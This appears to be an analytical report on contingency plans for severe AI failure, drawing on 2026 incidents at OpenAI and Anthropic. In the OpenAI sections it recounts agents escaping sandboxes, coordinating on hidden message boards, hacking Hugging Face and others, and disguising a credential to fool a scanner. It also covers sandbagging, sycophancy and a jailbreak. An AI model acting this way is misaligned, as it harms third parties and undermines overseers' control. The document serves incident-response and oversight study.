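# Contingency Plans and Option Value for Severe AI Failure at Developers

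## What a contingency plan for severe AI failure is

A contingency plan sets out in advance who will respond to a specified failure, what they will do, what resources they will use, and what signal will trigger the response. A severe AI failure is a failure of a model or its safeguards that causes catastrophic harm, or harm that could become catastrophic before anyone undoes it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, need contingency plans because their safeguards sometimes fail and their models can now do serious damage.

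The threshold for catastrophe is partly a convention. California's AI safety law sets it at more than fifty deaths or more than one billion dollars in damage, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. But the second half of the definition matters at least as much as any number, because a model that has copied itself to an unknown server may have hurt nobody yet. A developer that waits for casualties before calling the failure severe will lose the hours when it could still have acted.

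### Where severe failure can arise

A developer takes a new model through several stages. It first trains the model, which learns to predict enormous amounts of text in pre-training, and attempts tasks and receives rewards for success in reinforcement learning (RL). Staff test the model, including for dangerous skills such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. The company's employees then start using it in their work. Customers usually get it last, either as an online service or, from some companies, by downloading the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) groups the company's protections by much the same stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

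An AI model can cause harm before it is released. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. A model can also be stolen before release, and thieves who copy its weights can run it without the developer's filters and monitors. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, notes that merely possessing a hazardous model is a risk if security is too weak to prevent theft.

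Internal use widens what a model can touch. OpenAI's employees can let a model reach the wider internet, the workplace chat system Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's account. A model with that sort of access could sabotage the developer's own research, for instance by doing safety experiments slightly worse than it is able to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a term for this in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026): "diffuse sandbagging", deliberate underperformance spread thinly over many tasks. The company also judges there that catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it knows of, or that appear only in certain contexts, is less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company. (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.)

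Deliberate misuse by people is a separate risk, and it grows when a model is released. The more users a model has, the more likely it is that some of them want help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and a trick that gets past the safeguards for one user may work for thousands.

Loss of control is the gravest case, but people use the term for very different things. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition, which requires only that human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and that the consequences could be catastrophic.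 California's attorney general uses the term more broadly still in a lawsuit against OpenAI, counting the Hugging Face breach among 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That breach hardly qualifies under the Safety Report's definition, since OpenAI was able to pause its models in the research clusters and did so immediately afterwards. The Safety Report's definition is also better for planners, because preparation can change how costly it is to regain control.

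### Prevention, response, contingency planning and continuity

Suppose a developer's engineers use an unreleased model as a coding agent, and one night a monitor flags the agent for uploading a large encrypted file to a server nobody recognises. The file may contain the model's own weights, or it may be a clumsy backup.

Prevention is everything that should have stopped the upload, including training that makes the model less inclined to try and network rules that block the connection if it does. Incident response begins with the alert, when staff check it, cut the connection and look for other copies of the agent doing the same. Contingency planning happens months earlier, when someone works out what the night shift would need. This includes deciding whether the engineer on duty may stop every instance of the model without first waking an executive, and whom she should call if the upload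 has finished and the server is in another country. *Deployment corrections* (2023) was an early attempt to work out such plans for AI models, for cases where risk management before release falls short.

Business continuity aims instead to keep the company's essential work going while the model is off. The two can conflict, because continuity managers want service back and responders may want the model to stay off. But a good continuity plan also makes a shutdown easier to order. Gruetzemacher argues that, in whole societies, decision-makers are more likely to authorise drastic containment if they know that the side effects will be manageable. The same should hold for a company, since an executive who knows that an older model can take over customers' work within hours has less reason to delay a shutdown.

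### The incident response cycle, and what AI changes in it

Computer security teams follow a standard incident response sequence, which Gruetzemacher takes from a guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The steps are preparation, detection, containment, removal of the cause, recovery, and review. Lessons from the review are used in the next round of preparation. AI makes each step harder in a different way.

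Preparation has to allow for the possibility that the developer's own model is the adversary. A model that can search the company's documents and code can read any response plan stored there. Preparation also takes substantial resources. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference (the running of models) it monitors.

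A model's misbehavior can be hard to detect because the model often uses access that its users gave it, so there may be no break-in to notice. Somani and colleagues add that models may behave differently in tests than in use. Some alerts will stay ambiguous, like the encrypted file, so a plan needs a rule for what to do when in doubt. OpenAI adopted one in August 2026. When its monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The alert is a trigger, an observation chosen in advance that starts a planned action, and the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

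Containment means stopping an incident from spreading before anyone has removed its cause. With AI, it usually has to cover every running copy of a model at once, since the copies share the same weights and may share the same fault. OpenAI built its *Control Room* system to do this. It halts the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and is designed to stop the workloads if the system goes down too. However, it governs OpenAI's own research infrastructure and can't stop a copy on someone else's machines. Gruetzemacher lists what an escaped model would depend on (data centres, networks, power, factories, robots), and much of that is outside the developer's control.

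He also recommends different containment for different causes. For accidental loss of control, such as when many agents interact faster than people can follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that trip quickly and reset, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. For a model that works to undermine its overseers, he recommends a planned escalation with authorisation at each step, because such a model adapts. The distinction is sensible, but responders will often not know early in an incident which of the two they face, which is a reason to choose first measures that suit both.

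Engineers can usually find and correct the faulty code when ordinary software fails, but a model's dispositions are spread across a vast number of parameters. Retraining the model until the bad behaviour no longer appears does not prove that the cause is gone. Gruetzemacher adds that a contained system may have left dormant copies on other devices that could restart once responders lift the restrictions. He therefore insists that responders neutralise the threat before they relax containment.

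Recovery often means rollback, the return to an earlier model or configuration. Anthropic's 2025 policy, which METR quotes, said the company would replace a released model it could not adequately protect with one below the dangerous level of capability. Rollback works when the problem is the model's capabilities, but it works less well if the earlier model came out of the same flawed training, and it does nothing about stolen weights.

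Finally, review can become a condition for continuing training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run, and its guidelines for that documentation cover the investigation of misalignment incidents. But OpenAI also expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, so investigators may then rely on a model closely related to the one they are investigating.

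### Safety frameworks and the gap that Mengesha sees

Most of what developers have published about severe failure is in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, the first company adopted one that September, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one.

The typical framework pairs thresholds with safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards before deploying it. A Critical model poses a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also counts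 if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, considers this approach lopsided. He accepts that prevention deserves the larger effort, but argues that even 99 percent reliable prevention will let something through, and that developers write their policies as though it won't. When prevention fails, he argues, AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments will be learning one another's intentions during the crisis. He finds no explicit trigger or response in current frameworks for some situations, such as a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems but fails to improve itself further, so that nobody can tell how dangerous it is.

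Mengesha's explanation is mainly economic. Everyone benefits from readiness, but the company that keeps staff on standby or slows its work bears the cost. A written trigger also takes away discretion that managers may want to keep in dealings with rivals and regulators. He also cites experiments with climate games, in which players who prefer to cooperate stop investing once they are unsure where the catastrophic threshold lies, because each expects the others to invest less. The analogy is only suggestive, because a few AI companies that watch each other closely are in a different position from players in a laboratory game. Mengesha proposes a public registry where the parties show each other beforehand what they would do if a given event happened.

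Mengesha grants that the frameworks include firm commitments to halt and name the bodies that decide. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Some of these conditions are explicit. Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. OpenAI's instruction for a Critical model is to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards that would meet the standard.

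Still, the count makes the companies' commitments look stronger than they are. NVIDIA's entry under halting development only refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". For Google DeepMind, METR quotes examples of when the company will deem a risk acceptable, which falls short of a promise to stop. Under the OpenAI passage on deployment, an internal group can find the safeguards insufficient, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.

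The count is also out of date for Anthropic. The company's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In its published history of the changes, Anthropic (2026) states that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even where the policy does not require it. Late in 2026 it used that freedom to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had prompted the decision, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The delay may well have been wise, but outsiders could not have predicted it from a published trigger, as Mengesha wants them to be able to do.

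Developers do sometimes act on their triggers. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its framework had committed it to pausing development at that threshold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI acted before it had established that Astra had reached the threshold. However, the pause it announced that day was not a general halt and covered only activities with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

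A halting clause of this kind is a contingency plan for one failure, in which the developer learns through testing that a model's capabilities have outrun the safeguards. It would be of little use to the engineer with the encrypted file. Some developers plan for response as well as prevention, and have provisions for her situation. Amazon's framework includes procedures for escalating and remedying reported incidents, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section that covers steps from detection and triage to external reporting.

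A narrower version of Mengesha's complaint has better support. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls the mitigations for loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" and scores every company below 25 percent on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Both studies date from 2025, before OpenAI created its 30-minute rule and its Control Room. Those tools improve a developer's ability to stop its own machines, but they do not specify what the developer will ask of a cloud provider or government when the machines belong to someone else.

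### Irreversible steps and unknown odds

Whoever sets a trigger must decide how much evidence is enough to stop. Stopping too late can be a worse mistake than stopping unnecessarily, because its effects may be irreversible. A developer can resume a paused training run, at some loss, but it cannot recall weights that it has published or that a thief has copied.

The developer also cannot simply multiply harms by their probabilities, because under deep uncertainty the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that produces them. Mengesha warns that under these conditions, plans built on a forecast tend to end in gridlock, because nobody accepts the assumptions, or in overconfidence.

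Option value is the value of being able to decide later instead of now. A developer that holds a model back for a month can still release it, and may learn from further tests whether it should, but it can't reverse the decision once it has published the weights. Waiting also has a large disadvantage in this industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called his company's six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

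## OpenAI's halted training runs of 2026

OpenAI stopped training, testing or using some of its most capable models several times in 2026, after models got round the limits it had set for them. Its published accounts give dates, and sometimes times to the minute, for the warnings its staff received and what they did next, so outsiders can check how a developer's response worked. The timeline comes mostly from OpenAI. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at the company investigating the most serious incident, but METR (2026) concentrated on how the models behaved between July 7 and July 13, before OpenAI's main response began on July 19.

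### The paused long-running model

The earliest of these halts was small. OpenAI had trained a model to work unattended for very long periods and allowed limited, monitored use within the company. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what went wrong. In one task, staff had told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the task's public instructions asked for results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed computing environment it ran in, to publish them there. In another task, it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught such behaviour, and the company paused access.

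Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. That judgement looks lenient in one case, where the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command happened to time out.

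It was still a sensible way to end a pause, because OpenAI checked its repairs against the failures that had caused the pause. But a replay can only test for failures that someone has already seen. When OpenAI published its account on July 20, limited access had been back for several weeks, and the company's security staff were uncovering a much worse failure that same day.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

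Between July 11 and July 13, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI was testing how well the models could attack software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models ran as agents, taking many steps on their own with software tools, in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents that could not solve their tasks went looking for the answers. They reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages, and guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions. Thousands of agents found a way out of the sandbox and hundreds took part in the attack, as Kahn reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). The agents coordinated on a message board they had improvised inside the package service.

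Staff had seen parts of this weeks earlier, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning in the research network. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

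The agents' traffic crashed the service on July 4. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found that the agents had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Colleagues had come across the message board twice, but the leaders of the response either did not know about it or did not see why it mattered. Cybersecurity tests restarted on July 7. By July 8 the agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

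The July 5 responders found the vulnerability, closed it and told the supplier, which would have been a respectable response to an ordinary computer break-in. But the agents had also developed a habit of looking for vulnerabilities, which OpenAI's training may have strengthened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their tools failed, and were sometimes rewarded for it. OpenAI repaired the service and then gave models with the same habits access to it again. A restart after an AI incident should therefore depend on the model's behaviour as well as the state of the software.

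OpenAI could also have taken the easier precaution of removing tasks its models had never solved from the test, or letting agents give up on them. Either change might have taken away much of the motive for cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

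The June 27 decision is more troubling than the July 5 one because the monitoring had worked. OpenAI says its current system for reading models' written reasoning would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, though the company improved its monitoring with hindsight. But a page achieves little if the person who receives it lets the test continue, as the on-call staff did in June. The 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted afterwards addresses this problem by requiring staff to pause a test unless they can show that the alert is false. The June 27 alert was not false, so the rule would have required them to pause the test two weeks before the break-in.

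### Shutting down every copy

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI learned of its own part in the break-in about a week after it ended. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed its data. OpenAI's response began with a July 19 alert about a different incident, an attack by agents on its own infrastructure. While investigating that attack, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They exchanged findings with Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI made its involvement public on July 21.

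Within hours on July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. They also blocked the test from running anywhere in the company. Shutting down the main research model behind the attack took longer. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with its model family had stopped and the weights were locked away. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model and models derived from it. On July 29, it shut down another little-used saved version from the same family.

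That version may have been harmless, but it was running ten days after the alert. A plan to stop every copy of a model depends on an accurate list of the copies, including test versions and descendants. That list is best compiled before an emergency.

Stopping the one model would not have been enough either. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. Responders to a human break-in also look for what the intruder left behind, but the search is more urgent with AI agents because any other model with access to the same storage may find and use those tools.

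### What the halts covered and cost

OpenAI never shut down all of its research. It halted particular models and kinds of work, for different periods and on different conditions:

| What OpenAI stopped | When | Condition for resuming | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of the long-running model | Before July 2026 | New safeguards, tested on replayed failures | Limited access restored some weeks before July 20 |
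| The research model behind the break-in, and its derivatives | July 19–29 | Case-by-case approval under tighter restrictions | Research model deactivated and encrypted |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks from late July | Stronger research security and wider monitoring | Resumed by August 18 |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Disclosed August 18 | Evidence of alignment from smaller runs | Still on hold on August 26 |
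| Training, testing and tool use with the most capable models | After September 20 | Gap closed, and further attempts to break the defences | Resumed October 1 |

In July, OpenAI first paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then went through the remaining work piece by piece. It gave safety and alignment research priority for moving into the more secure environments. That order makes sense, because a blanket halt would also have stopped the research OpenAI needed to end the halt. But it also meant that some of the first work to return involved the models OpenAI trusted least.

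OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, but its August 18 account gives no monetary figure for them. The company moved staff to security, safety and alignment. The monitoring overhead is roughly 20 percent but varies considerably by type of work. The largest loss may be the time OpenAI held back its biggest run while competitors continued theirs, which never appears in financial accounts.

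### The alert of September 20

By September OpenAI had tightened its networks, extended its monitoring and adopted the 30-minute rule. An incident on September 20 tested all three measures. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reports that an agent in training had to identify a person from biographical clues using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, the agent looked for a way around the restrictions and found a gap in the network filtering. It used the gap to reach a public chatbot, sent it a test question about France, and then sent it 18 requests for help with the task.

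OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers began reviewing it three minutes later, according to a report by broadcaster CCTV in 新京报, a Beijing newspaper. An automatic stop should have ended the run but failed to trigger. Staff stopped the run manually two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

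The network filter failed, but detection worked and people responded almost at once. The serious failure was the delay in stopping the run. A faulty automatic switch is foreseeable, and the reviewers were there to make up for it. Since the alert was correct, they should have paused the run within half an hour under the 30-minute rule, but they took about five times as long.

The rule covers only the most severe alerts, so the reviewers may have been working under a looser one. OpenAI considered the incident less severe than its earlier ones, and a few questions to a chatbot do seem harmless compared with the attack on Hugging Face. If that is why nobody hurried, the mistake was in how alerts were ranked. The safety case for the run (the structured argument that it was safe enough to proceed) relied on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. Once the model did reach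 it, nobody could be sure that it would do nothing more than question a chatbot.

An escaped agent can do a lot in two and a half hours. On May 26, according to the times in OpenAI's technical report, agents took 78 minutes to go from requesting a file on Hugging Face to running two relay programs there.

Unclear authority may explain part of the delay. On August 26, 25 days before the alert, OpenAI's listed tasks still included settling who could decide to pause or terminate activity, isolate systems and approve a restart after a misalignment incident. The reviewers may also have known they could stop the run but had no practised way to do it once the automatic stop had failed. The trading firm Knight Capital was in roughly that position when it lost control of its program in 2012. Fixing unclear authority requires a written rule that names the person on shift, while fixing a missing procedure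 requires tools and training.

OpenAI could detect either problem by disabling the automatic stop on a test run one night, without telling the shift, and timing how long the run continues. The timing has to start at the alert. The Control Room's figure of 35 seconds starts at the decision to intervene, so even a system that fast would have saved little on September 20 if most of the time was spent reaching a decision.

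This may not have been the only lapse that weekend. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.

### The restart on October 1

OpenAI disclosed on September 25 that it had stopped the affected run and then decided to pause all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. Micah Carroll, who leads its preparedness work on AI that improves itself, described a broader halt that covered all inference for those models. The company decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. Giving up a model over an incident it regarded as fairly minor was a stricter response than any OpenAI made after the warnings in May and June.

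Before resuming the rest, OpenAI required staff to confirm that they had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming (attacking their own defences to find weaknesses). For the red-teaming, it assembled teams of agents from its models with the strongest hacking skills. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes, and used them to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. Engineers made repairs and improved the monitoring and shutdown systems. Training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the incident.

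Conditions like these are much better than a promise to restart when things look safe. But the standard that OpenAI reports having met is weaker than it sounds. The red-teaming found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while evading the monitors, which does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that the monitors would detect. Detectable routes are acceptable only if somebody stops the agent promptly after detection, and on September 20 nobody did. The improvements to the shutdown system therefore matter at least as much as closing the gap.

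In August, OpenAI red-teamed its research environment during the two-week pause and announced controls designed to prevent a single compromised component from opening a path to the internet. A month later, a single gap in the filtering opened such a path, and the company added blocks at two independent layers. The autumn effort seems to have been more thorough, though OpenAI set the test, carried it out and judged the result itself. Its findings included a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and OpenAI has since made red-teaming with large amounts of computing power part of the safety cases that decide whether training may proceed, according to its statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

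Outside checks have been limited. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

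The most lasting change is that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls the substitute an "offline world", made up largely of stored web pages on which agents can practise browsing. The company intends to keep training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that it has not explained what those improvements would look like. OpenAI disclosed the halt within five days, but it did not announce the resumption until October 23, more than three weeks after training had resumed.

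### Telling the people affected

OpenAI notified Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents to the break-in, but others waited far longer. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company did not tell Australia until 84 days later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

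A delay in disclosing an incident can include both the time the developer takes to discover it and the time it then takes to tell others. OpenAI began a broad review of its models' past activity after July, and has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of these delays may therefore be mostly failures of detection. A plan should measure the two intervals separately, because better monitoring shortens only the first. Legal reporting deadlines may also depend on when the developer discovered the incident.

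OpenAI knew about at least one incident and withheld it for weeks while it dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. Its agents had taken over a German wiki to use as a message board. OpenAI explained, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question, to be written up in research publications. It followed a conventional security playbook for the Hugging Face attack because that incident had affected the security of others. It is now working on a framework for disclosing misalignment incidents.

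This is a believable account of how the company had worked. It fits the fact that an internal team's observation in late May never led to an adequate response. But the operator of a hijacked website needs to know about the hijacking regardless of which department at the developer studies the cause. The practical remedy is to have any effect on people outside the company trigger notification, without first having to settle whether the event was a security breach or a research finding.

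OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had not affected its customers' data. That may be right, but the company later disclosed that agents in some other incidents had leaked ChatGPT users' private images. Customers would therefore have been wrong to take the first statement as reassurance about OpenAI's agents in general.

Some incidents also happen during tests run by outside evaluators. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another lab's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside companies, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute suggested that a lack of explicit instructions about using the internet may have contributed. A developer can't rely on being able to stop such a test itself, so it has to agree with the evaluator beforehand who will end the test and who will tell the affected companies.

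### Whether OpenAI's framework already required a halt

OpenAI defends its record partly by pointing out that the test was unusual, since the agents ran without the safeguards that its customers' models have. In a later experiment, the customer version's software and instructions reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That result is useful evidence about the risk to customers, but it does little to show that research is safe. A developer that removes safeguards to measure a dangerous ability depends more on containment and monitoring, and OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover this test.

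Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts argued soon after the break-in that OpenAI's models had shown a Critical level of cyber capability. If they were right, the *Preparedness Framework*'s instruction to halt further development should have applied in July. OpenAI determined only on August 7 that Astra might have Critical capability, and it presents that finding as separate from the Hugging Face incident.

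The framework lists novel attacks on hardened targets as a sign of Critical capability. OpenAI's technical report describes something that closely resembles this. It concludes that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments" and explains how they found unknown flaws and combined them. In OpenAI's favour, the attack took hundreds of agents and a great deal of computing, and the agents started with credentials that people had carelessly left on the internet. However, real attackers also use leaked credentials, and anyone with enough hardware can run a model hundreds of times. The critics seem to have the stronger argument, although what counts as a hardened target under the framework is open to dispute.

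The disagreement affects the conditions for resuming development more than the decision to stop. OpenAI shut down the research model within days and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, so it did much of what a Critical finding would have required. But under the framework, such a finding would also have barred further development until the company had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard. A developer could avoid this disagreement by stating in its framework that a real incident counts as evidence of capability, with the same consequences as a test result.

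### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic has this problem too. It found three incidents in 141,006 of its evaluation runs, or about one in 47,000. This rate does not show that Anthropic's models are safer than OpenAI's, because the companies run different tests and may count incidents differently. A rate per run is also a poor guide to severity. The Hugging Face attack was one incident, but it involved hundreds of agents and lasted for days.

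The rate is more useful for deciding how to staff a response. A developer carrying out 47,000 comparable runs a week should expect about one incident a week, often at night or on a weekend (September 20, 2026, was a Sunday).

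## Withdrawing a model that is already in use

OpenAI's halts in 2026 mostly disrupted its own research. Withdrawing a model from customers also affects people outside the company, who may have built their work around it and have no say in the timing. But a developer can restrict a model without withdrawing it entirely, because it controls who can send the model requests and what the model may do with them.

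### Limits short of a full shutdown

*Deployment corrections*, by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes five kinds of restriction on a released model. It focuses on models that customers reach through an API, an interface that passes requests from a customer's software to the developer's servers. The developer can refuse, slow or filter any of these requests.

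| What the developer restricts | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block suspected attackers, or admit only customers on an approved list | Attackers may take over an approved account |
| Frequency | Cap requests per hour, or the number of users or applications | Slows misuse without ending it |
| Features | Filter dangerous outputs, shorten the text the model can take in, stop customers from retraining it | Blocks some harmless work |
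| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut the model off from web browsing and other tools | The developer has to know what its customers are doing |
| The whole model | Remove it from the market, cut its power or delete it | Breaks customers' software |

A developer can restrict access to a model for some customers and return the rest to an older one. Suppose its staff discover a customer using the model to design a dangerous pathogen. Closing the account stops that customer, but others may know the same trick. O'Brien, Ee and Williams propose that the developer call an emergency meeting and restrict the model to an approved list of safety-critical customers. Everyone else would use the previous generation of the model until engineers fixed the problem.

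Their process condenses the standard incident response cycle into four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. During preparation, the developer agrees on fallbacks with customers and decides who may order a shutdown. During execution, it moves critical customers to those fallbacks. After repairing and testing the model, preferably with outside help, the developer decides whether to bring it back.

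Much depends on who may order a shutdown. *Deployment corrections* describes an invented scenario in which a model starts giving strange answers at one in the morning. By five the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the system. The playbook allows the team's leader to shut the model down, and the leader does so while the chief executive is asleep. In August 2026, OpenAI was still settling who had this kind of authority.

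At the end of 2024, Tech Policy Press (2024) found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked detailed plans for incidents after release. Developers have since introduced safeguards and limits on access for some models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and outputs. It offered a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, only to selected partners who defend software against attack. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request.

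These are mostly filters and approved lists, which are also useful in ordinary business. There is less public evidence of preparations that bring in no sales, such as fallbacks agreed with critical customers.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update shows how a withdrawal can go when the developer wants it and has a replacement ready. The company finished releasing the update in ChatGPT on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

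Changing the instructions first was sensible because it was quick and allowed time for the slower repair, restoring the previous version of the model. That repair was as easy as such repairs get, since the previous version had been serving the same users a few days earlier and nobody was trying to prevent its return, but it still took a day. A developer facing a more dangerous fault would need either a faster way to switch models or a willingness to suspend service until the switch was complete.

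In its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI reported that its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. It has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when test results are good. This should also help with rollbacks, because a developer that waits for a measurement to confirm what its testers have noticed will be slow to withdraw a model.

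### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the department had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

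The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the method amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack Fable had demonstrated. The company stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so Amazon and the government could check it.

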